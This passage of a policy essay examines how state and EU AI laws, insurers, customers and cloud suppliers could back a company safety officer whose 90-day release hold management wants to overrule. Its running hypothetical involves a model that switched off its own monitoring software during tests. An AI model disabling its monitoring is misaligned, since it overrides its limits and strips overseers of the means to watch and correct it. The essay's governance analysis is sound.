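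The model in the example switched off its monitoring software during tests. If the testers were trying to find out whether it would do that, the company has no incident to report. If it happened during an ordinary coding test, the company may have one. Management and the officer could easily disagree about a test's purpose after seeing the result, so the officer should ask testers to write down the purpose beforehand.

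The company must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The three laws don't specifically require it to add that the safety officer disagreed, but they forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If management announces that the model's safeguards are sound, the officer's memo would be strong evidence of what management knew at the time.

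New York could require more without passing another law. The RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The office could use that power to make companies report, within 72 hours, any decision to override a safety officer's hold.

From 2028, Illinois will come closer to checking the officer's position by requiring every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the company, must check whether it is complying with the law and its own framework. The company pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor's report must assess internal controls in detail, including the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework.

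An auditor could use this provision to ask whether the officer has enough staff, how often management has overruled the officer, and why the last officer left. The auditor may see unredacted documents. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and even the attorney general receives a redacted version. An annual audit would probably come too late to settle a dispute over a single release, but management would know that an outsider was going to examine its conduct.

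### Fines measured in minutes

The 90-day hold costs $3.8 billion, or about $42 million a day. California's maximum fine of $1 million equals the cost of about 34 minutes of the hold, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeat violation equals the cost of less than two hours. California would have to prove about 3,800 separate violations for its fines to match the cost of the full hold.

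An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set higher fines than the final law. It would have let the attorney general seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*. Even $30 million would have been a small sum for a large AI company.

A company may still want to avoid a lawsuit because its customers would learn that it broke its own safety rules. The damage to its reputation could matter far more than the fine, especially if banks and hospitals depend on the model. But that damage is hard to predict, and a chief executive who is convinced the model is safe will probably discount it.

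The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For the company in the example, with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, or about the cost of four weeks of the hold. This is by far the largest of the fines, but it is still less than a third of the hold's total cost.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU act relies less on fines because the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against the model itself. The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries this risk. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 92 lets the Commission examine a model, with the help of independent experts.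 Article 93 lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable.

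Commitment 8 of that chapter requires companies to define who is responsible for systemic risk at all levels, from the board's oversight down to the teams that do the work. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to promote a healthy risk culture, in which employees can challenge decisions and those who assess risks are independent enough to do so without bias. Companies may not retaliate against a worker who tells the authorities about a systemic risk.

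These promises are especially relevant to a safety officer because the state laws do not cover the officer's budget. An officer whose tests had stopped for lack of computing power could point to a specific commitment that management had broken. But management could give the officer everything in Commitment 8, listen to the officer's objections and still release the model, because the code does not require the officer's consent. It also does not require management to get an outsider's consent before dismissing the officer.

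The Commission also has no power outside the EU. If a quarter of the new model's sales were in the EU, a 90-day ban there would cost the company about $750 million of the $3 billion in sales at stake. The company could release the model in the United States first, and an accident there could still affect Europe.

### Proposals to let American governments stop a model

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 in New York at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities, including by restricting a model's deployment in the state. It would also let the state's AI office limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

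The bill would also require evaluations by state-licensed independent examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners would need the same technical background as the companies' researchers to keep companies from "being able to run circles around them". He pointed out that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review.

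Much of the argument in Congress concerns the Frontier Act, the main federal bill, and a draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would not require evaluators to have a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

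Licensing would give evaluators a reason to be strict, because one who approved a dangerous model to please a client could lose the right to work. But few people can evaluate these models well, and a slow or politically minded licensing office could exclude some of them. For a safety officer, the main benefit would be a second opinion from someone management could not easily dismiss as an amateur.

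The case for going through a court is that a judge can protect a company from a government that wants to punish it. This matters to Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, notes that President Trump has called the company an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Calvin objects that the draft sets an enormously high bar. Lansing, citing Politico, describes that bar as an imminent risk of the model killing more than 50 people.

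The model in the 90-day example would probably not meet that test. The damage from an accident might be mostly financial, and the officer wants the 90 days to find out why the model misbehaved. A government that must prove imminent danger needs to know the cause before it can secure the time to investigate it.

The draft would also override some state laws. Calvin thought part of its wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous models, and Mowshowitz doubted that the draft was better than no federal law. Amodei replied publicly to Calvin, conceding that Anthropic could have handled the matter better but pointing out that it had helped to pass SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version.

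A narrower bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a model. That ability would help after a release went wrong, but an officer would also need the authority to use it. Congress has been slow to settle these questions, and in November Snyder still cited the lack of federal AI policy as a reason for states to act.

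### Staff, speed and politics

In September 2026, little more than three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, New York's AI office. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. In November, Attorney General James announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state emergency agencies.

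These offices can hire more people, and New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the money need not come from other public services. Finding the right people will be harder, because they could earn far more at the company. To judge the officer's hold, a regulator would need someone who could read the failed tests and decide whether management's other safeguards would catch the behavior.

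The laws also don't let a regulator delay a launch while it reviews a dispute. If the regulator first hears of the dispute on launch day, its investigation can still establish who broke which rule, but customers will already be using the model by then.

Political support for the state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. It adds that a later White House framework called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hurt American innovation.

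Complying with several similar state laws is costly for a company that sells nationwide. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites the different reporting deadlines in California and New York as an example. A single strong federal law would be simpler and could protect officers in every state. A weak one that overrode state laws could remove the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 without replacing them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

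| Test | State laws | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Partial: California courts can block retaliation, but management needs nobody's consent to dismiss the officer | Partial: the law and the code forbid retaliation against people who report dangers |
| Resources | None: no state protects the officer's budget | Partial: companies that sign the code promise adequate staff, money and computing power |
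| Information | Moderate: regulators receive reports and employees' warnings but have few experts | Fairly strong: the Commission can examine models itself |
| Enforcement | Weak: the fines are small and no state can stop a release | Fairly strong: the Commission can have a model withdrawn, but only in Europe |
| Durability | Moderate: the laws need no company's consent, but Congress could override them | Fairly strong for the act, weaker for the voluntary code |
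| Willingness | Uncertain: regulators lose no sales in a delay but may face political pressure | Uncertain: the Commission also wants AI companies to invest in Europe |

### Should the law bind the company or protect the officer?

One could argue that a regulator should not support an individual employee, because the company builds the model, earns the money and should answer for the damage. A duty on the company still applies if the officer is lazy, mistaken or friendly with management, or if the post is empty. It also lets the company organize its safety work as it likes. A law that singles out one officer may let other executives treat safety as that person's problem and blame the officer when something goes wrong.

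This is a good argument for binding the company, which all four laws do. It is a weaker one against protecting the officer, because a regulator can enforce a duty only if it learns that someone has broken it. Snyder told StateScoop that much of what regulators and the public know about AI risks comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who speak up, sometimes harming their careers. A state with few AI specialists needs those employees more than a well-staffed agency would.

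The law could combine the two by requiring a short delay. If the safety officer objected to a release in writing, the company would have to send the objection and the test results to the regulator and wait ten days. The regulator could then ask a court to extend the delay, or do nothing and let the company proceed. The officer could delay a release this way but not veto it permanently.

In the 90-day example, a ten-day standstill would cost the company about $420 million. Because a mistaken objection would be so expensive, the law might allow only one standstill per model unless new evidence appeared. Management could not avoid the standstill by dismissing the officer if the objection remained in force after the officer left. The regulator would still have to find an expert within those ten days who could explain to a judge why the other 80 were necessary.

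## Could insurers make management listen?

An insurer that covers an AI company could lose a great deal of money over a dangerous release, whereas a regulator that wrongly allows the release loses none. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to take a safety officer's warning seriously before anything goes wrong. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) lists the ways insurers control their customers' behavior. They inspect the business, make safety standards a condition of coverage, charge careless customers more and reject claims from customers who break the terms. They can also refuse to insure a company at all. Trout works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, though he did this research before he joined it.

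Steam boiler insurance is the classic example of insurers influencing management on safety. Boilers often exploded in nineteenth-century America. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and an owner who ignored a cracked plate could lose the policy. An engineer who wanted to shut down an unsafe boiler therefore had an ally in the insurer, which would have to pay if the boiler exploded.

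Four conditions have to hold before an insurer can do the same for an AI safety officer:

- The company must be legally liable for the harm, or the insurer will have nothing to pay.
- The company must need the insurance, or management can simply go without it.
- The insurer must be able to measure the risk well enough to tell a careful company from a careless one.
- The possible loss must be small enough for the insurer to pay.

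The second condition can give insurers enormous power. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so shipowners became unwilling to carry the oil, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

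### How nuclear insurance works

American nuclear power nearly meets all four conditions. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which encouraged private investment in reactors by limiting what their owners would owe the public after an accident. In return, owners must be able to pay up to that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the 2025 figures.

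| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge on the second layer | The same owners | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor, or $0.75 billion in total |
| Beyond that | Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

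The first three layers add up to a little over $16 billion. Reactor owners pay for the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls this second layer a self-insurance system and notes that it charges every large reactor equally. A company with four reactors could therefore owe more than $630 million because of a mistake at another company's plant, which gives it a strong interest in how other owners run their plants.

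The average nuclear plant site paid only about $1.5 million in 2025 for its first-layer policy, and its owner would hardly notice if that doubled. Losing the policy would be far more serious, because the law requires the coverage and American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that sells it. Ordinary business insurance could not replace it, since all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

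The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. The commission added this rule after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) provides this coverage. It is a mutual, so the companies it insures also own it.

NEIL can draw on the judgment of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded within months of Three Mile Island. The institute's inspectors visit each plant regularly and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. They report their findings to the plant's chief executive, and the institute has shown the grades to the industry's chief executives when they meet. NEIL takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs the company money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers. This makes it much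 harder for management to ignore a safety manager whose complaints match the inspectors' findings.

Critical safety incidents then fell by more than a factor of ten while each plant produced more energy, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. He also reports that by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000.

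It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting plants and could shut them down. The government also made the insurance compulsory. Price-Anderson caps an owner's liability, which leaves the public exposed to very large accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) still considers nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

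### Why insurers often do less

Insurance can make companies more careless, because the insurer will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of what insurers do to influence behavior merely limits this added carelessness, and rarely makes customers safer than they would have been without insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) summarizes the evidence that supports the skeptics. Some insurers charged too little in order to win customers, or failed to coordinate with one another. Others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

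An insurer that encouraged secrecy would be a serious problem for a safety officer. A liability insurer pays for legal claims, so it can save money by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could be used as evidence of negligence. An AI company's insurer might likewise prefer that the safety officer never write the memo that could persuade directors to support a hold.

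The optimists reply that insurers often know more than governments. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out that regulators are not paid for performance and on average have no better information than others. Trout answers that insurance improves safety where companies had too little reason to be careful. AI developers are in that position because they are racing for market share and a large enough accident would cost more than some of them could pay.

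Cyber insurance offers evidence for both sides. CSIS says that it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' defenses. Trout sees recent progress, since insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication. An insurer can test an AI model cheaply before anything goes wrong, which it cannot do with a reactor. But it may learn little from a test in March about the model a company wants to release in September.

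### What AI companies can buy

Until recently, most business insurance neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Trout reports that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots or copyright violations. Catastrophes were less likely to be covered, because those policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

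Insurers are now withdrawing from the ordinary risks too. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, has drafted generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of the requests.

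The insurers have sensible reasons. CSIS says generative AI clearly fails three parts of a standard nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses and the insurer's ability to see what the customer is doing. Many companies also rely on the same few models, so one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Asianet Newsable quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could not afford such a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

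CSIS calls it "regulating by withdrawal" when insurers exclude AI from their policies. An insurer that does this is fully protected from AI claims and no longer has any reason to help a safety officer.

A few specialist insurers tie coverage to inspection. Munich Re itself evaluated the AI mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures, and Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance before it will cover a company. CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026. But even the largest specialist policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

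The leading developers need much more coverage than that. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure, according to Semafor. OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, or creating a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures. A captive might save money, but it would be a poor backer for a safety officer because management would control it.

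Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same thing in its October 2026 IPO filing. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the money or expertise to cover the harm. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has promised some reimbursements with no upper limit. Its insurance also did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

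That settlement was for a past dispute over books. An accident that caused $100 billion in damage, like the one in the 90-day example, would cost more than 60 times as much.

### Would a higher premium stop the release?

In the 90-day example, each day of the hold costs about $42 million, and releasing the model now carries a 10 percent chance of an accident. If the accident would use up the whole policy, the insurer's expected loss rises by

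extra premium = 0.10 × policy limit.

Suppose the insurer adds that amount to the annual premium. Management would save money by accepting a hold only if the hold cost less than the extra premium.

| Policy limit | Extra annual premium | Length of hold that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the largest specialist policy | $5 million | 3 hours |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported coverage | $30 million | 17 hours |
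| $10 billion, the company's whole loss in the example | $1 billion | 24 days |
| $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the most that insurers could cover | $2 billion | 47 days |
| $38 billion | $3.8 billion | 90 days |

With the policies AI companies can buy today, the extra premium would not pay for one day of the hold. Even with $20 billion of coverage, Trout's ceiling, it would pay for only about half of the hold, and the company would have no reason to buy that much unless the law made it liable for the full amount. A real insurer would also charge for its costs and a profit margin, but if these raised the price by half, the extra premium on the $20 billion policy would be $3 billion, still less than the hold would cost.

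The premium could matter more in a dispute over a shorter hold. Suppose the chief executive believes that the chance of an accident is 1 percent, which makes the company's expected loss $100 million. The chief executive would then reject a two-week hold that costs about $590 million. But if an insurer shares the officer's estimate of 10 percent and demands an extra $1 billion for the $10 billion policy, the hold becomes the cheaper choice.

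Insurers can make management listen only if management cannot decline the insurance. A chief executive who thinks a policy costs ten times what it is worth will want to go without it, and a rich company can afford to. Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors, three times Trout's ceiling for commercial coverage.

### When refusing coverage would matter

Trout says general liability and cyber policies are practically a prerequisite for selling to large businesses. If an insurer canceled those policies, the company could lose customers for its existing models as well as the new one. Together, the models in the example would bring in $52 billion a year at the full rate, or about $12.8 billion over 90 days. If a share *q* of that revenue came from customers who stopped buying until the company was insured again, waiting would be cheaper when

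*q* × $12.8 billion > $3.8 billion,

or when *q* is more than about 30 percent. That is plausible for a company that sells mainly to banks, hospitals and other large organizations, and much less so for one that sells mostly to consumers.

An insurer would have far less influence if it excluded only the new model from coverage. At worst, nobody would buy the uninsured model for 90 days, which is roughly what would happen under the hold anyway, so management would have little to lose by releasing it.

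An insurer might also be unable to act quickly. Business policies usually run for a year, and many states restrict an insurer's right to cancel one early. If the company renewed its policy in January and the dispute began in March, the insurer might have to wait until the following January. The policy would therefore need to state in advance what happens if management releases a model during a hold.

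Insurance for directors and officers may be a more practical way to help a safety officer than catastrophe insurance. It pays when shareholders sue directors or officers, as Boeing's shareholders sued its board. Insurers can afford claims of this size, since Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Few people would join the board of a large company without this protection. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance.

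An insurer could ask every year whether management had overruled any safety hold and whether the board had heard about it. It would not need to understand the model to judge the answers. A company that lied could lose its coverage, because an insurer can generally cancel a policy it sold on the basis of a material false statement. Directors would have a personal reason to make sure they learned of a hold. This would get the officer a hearing with the board but no power to block a release, because a board that listened carefully and approved the release would still be a reasonable risk to insure.

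### Making insurance compulsory

Several proposals would bring AI closer to the nuclear model. Trout favors a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, leaving smaller accidents to the ordinary market. Developers could not use their own captive insurers to meet the requirement, and the law would encourage them to form a mutual insurer like NEIL. If they refused, the government could require insurers to offer the coverage through a joint pool. He thinks requiring coverage for every kind of AI accident would achieve less, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already give companies good reasons to avoid small accidents.

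An AI mutual would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool. Five developers would each have to promise $3 billion to match the pool's $15 billion second layer. The largest companies could afford that, and each would then have a strong reason to ask whether the other four were being careful.

The harder problem is that AI developers compete with each other. The utilities that created NEIL mostly served separate areas and could share their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence showed. A mutual's inspectors would need access to every member's unreleased models, and a member might suspect a rival of supporting the hold to catch up. Independent directors and inspectors could reduce that suspicion but probably not remove it.

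Trout also wants liability without fault for catastrophes, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. This would greatly help the safety officer. Under ordinary negligence law, a written warning can weaken the company's legal position, so its insurer may wish the warning did not exist. If the company has to pay whether or not it was careless, the warning costs the insurer nothing and may prevent a claim.

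Some possible accidents are too large for any private insurer to cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover them and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk through surveys designed to reward honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. If the government recalculated the fee quickly enough, a safety officer could point out to management that releasing a model before fixing it would increase the company's fee.

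Gabriel Weil, another law professor, would have courts charge for these risks through punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation for the victim's harm. Suppose one kind of AI accident usually costs $100 million, but one in every 1,000 would cost $1 trillion, which nobody could pay. A court could add $1 billion in punitive damages to each ordinary case ($1 trillion ÷ 1,000). The company would then pay for the risk of catastrophe through smaller accidents that it can survive. This works only if smaller accidents happen first and a court can credibly estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

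CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson but introducing it in stages. The first stage would be a national database of AI incidents, because insurers cannot set prices without records of losses. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organizations to check companies' safety claims, which would give insurers better evidence than management's word.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) doubts that nuclear insurance would transfer easily to AI, partly because companies and insurers might disagree about what counts as an "AI incident". If a customer's employee ignored an alarm after the model switched off its monitoring software, the developer's insurer could argue that the customer had caused the damage. CSIS acknowledges the more political objection that private insurers who set safety standards answer to their owners rather than voters, and need not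 consider harm their policies don't cover.

Another danger is that lawmakers would accept insurance as a substitute for regulation. The nuclear industry has had both, and its insurers have never had to decide alone whether a plant was safe to run. A liability cap copied from Price-Anderson would also be a compromise. In the 90-day example, a cap of $16 billion would leave other people to bear $84 billion of the damage. That is still better than the example's starting point, where the company pays only $10 billion.

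### Insurers on the six tests

| Test | AI insurers in 2026 | A compulsory mutual with no-fault liability |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | None: no known policy protects the officer's job | Weak: it could require notice of a dismissal, but no proposal says so |
| Resources | Weak: an insurer can demand safety work but seldom pays for it | Partial: it could fund its own research and testing |
| Information | Weak: few insurers can see how developers test models | Fairly strong: it could inspect every member |
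| Enforcement | Weak: a higher premium costs far less than a hold | Strong if releasing an uninsured model is illegal, moderate otherwise |
| Durability | Weak: either side can decline to renew | Fairly strong: only a new law could end the requirement |
| Willingness | Mixed: insurers dislike paying claims but can exclude AI instead | Fairly strong: members would pay for one another's accidents |

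An insurer could improve the first rating with a few sentences in the policy. The company would have to tell the insurer about any hold within a day, and about any plan to dismiss the safety officer while the hold lasted. If management released the model during the hold without the insurer's consent, the insurer would not pay for accidents the model caused.

In the 90-day example, the officer would then have the right to contact someone outside the company who had money at stake. The insurer could send its own engineers to examine the failed tests. But the size of the policy would affect how hard the insurer pressed management. With a $300 million limit, its expected loss from the release would be only $30 million, however much damage the accident did to others. Management could offer to pay that as an extra premium, and the insurer would have little reason to refuse.

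## Could major customers, cloud suppliers or investors back the officer?

An AI company pays its insurer little compared with the billions of dollars it receives from customers and owes to cloud suppliers. A customer or supplier dealing in sums that large could, if it chose, make management listen to a safety officer. The Navy had this power over reactor manufacturers because it was the only American buyer of warship reactors.

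No customer has similar leverage over Anthropic. Two unnamed customers came closest in 2025, when each accounted for 12 percent of its revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of a draft prospectus. *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (AdValorem, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra counts more than 11,900 customers that each paid Anthropic at least $100,000. OpenAI has made no public filing showing how much it depends on its largest customers.

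A customer that provided 12 percent of the company's revenue would get a meeting with the chief executive. The company in the 90-day example earns $40 billion a year from its existing models, so such a customer would pay it about $4.8 billion a year. If the customer stopped buying in protest at a release, the company would take about 289 days to lose the $3.8 billion that the hold would cost. Few businesses would give up a useful product for that long over a danger that falls mostly on other people.

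Smaller customers could do more if they acted together. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Much of its revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. But customers in different industries and countries have no easy way to coordinate, and they wouldn't normally learn that a safety officer had objected to a release.

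### Terms a customer could demand

Customers could at least use a contract to find out what was happening. Sharma advises buyers to negotiate for notice, remedies and an exit, and those terms cover much of what a safety officer would need. A buyer could also negotiate for access to test results and notice of the officer's removal.

Similar terms already exist outside AI safety. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has set minimum terms for contracts between financial firms, including banks and insurers, and their technology suppliers. The closest equivalent to a clause about the officer is in the Defense Department's proxy agreement for foreign-owned contractors.

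| Term | How it would help the officer | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when safeguards change | Management could not quietly drop the officer's veto before a release | Suppliers must tell EU financial firms about developments that could materially affect the service |
| Access to test results | The customer's own experts could judge the dispute | EU financial firms can inspect and audit suppliers of critical services |
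| Right to leave | Management would risk losing sales by overruling the officer | EU financial firms must be able to end a contract if a supplier's risk controls prove weak |
| Notice if the safety officer is removed | Customers would learn of a dismissal in time to object | A contractor with proxy holders needs one of them to consent before it removes its security officer |

The EU wrote its act to keep banks running, so the rights it gives them apply to services they already use. A bank's auditor could examine the model behind the bank's customer-service system, but would have a weak claim to see tests of the unreleased model under the hold.

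Telling thousands of customers about a hold effectively makes it public, so management might press the officer never to issue one. A better clause would require notice only if management overruled a hold or replaced the officer during one. Ordinary holds would stay private, and management could avoid embarrassment by respecting them.

Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving business customers onto multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for minimum spending and no right to cancel. A customer that signs one gives up its main threat, which is to leave, unless the contract lets it cancel when management overrules the safety officer.

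The right is also of little use to a customer that can't switch suppliers. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) raises this risk for businesses that rely on one supplier. Some investors guessed that Anthropic's two largest customers in 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both offer models from several companies, so they could steer their users to other models far more easily than a bank that has built its systems around Claude could switch.

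Even a customer that could switch suppliers may prefer to bargain over price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. A purchasing manager with such small savings will probably ask for a discount before asking who can dismiss the safety officer.

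### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to reduce its safeguards. The department was a very powerful customer and was using Claude in its systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but wanted to keep its bans on the military using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use.

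Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early events from the appeals court's opinion.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts |
| February 24 | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept such a term by February 27 |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
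| March 3 | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in the department's systems is a "significant supply chain risk" |
| March 6 | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August 27 | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on a parallel designation |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the exclusion by two votes to one |
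| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

*Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the California court found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The Washington case concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority in that case held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was part of that risk.

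The government's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*). This is a serious argument, because a commander can't easily plan operations around software whose maker may object to how the military uses it. Voters can also remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they have no say over Anthropic's board.

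Anthropic replies that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even if nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic argues that the decision conflicts with the California ruling. It warns that companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

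As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the ruling against Anthropic stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's power came from the supply-chain designation, which also affects the department's other suppliers, rather than from the size of its orders. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The Pentagon's own 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at the company's recent rate.

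Anthropic still refused, and its quarterly revenue rose from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion between the second and third quarters. That is reassuring for anyone who wants AI companies to resist pressure to drop their safeguards, but it also suggests that a customer may not be able to impose a hold for a safety officer, because management that can defy the Pentagon can probably defy a bank.

The dispute was about how the military could use a working model, while a hold concerns whether the model works safely at all. The Pentagon has its own reasons to avoid a model that switches off its monitoring software, and it might support an officer who wanted to find out why. In principle, it could exclude a company that had overruled its safety officer. But the Pentagon could use this power for or against the officer, depending on what its leaders wanted at the time. A contract that allows "any lawful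 use" also makes it hard for the supplier to insist on its own safeguards.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic depends much more on a few cloud companies than on any customer. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it computing power, own shares in it, and sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They also have competing models (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*).

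The table below combines the minimum spending figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) with the funding terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

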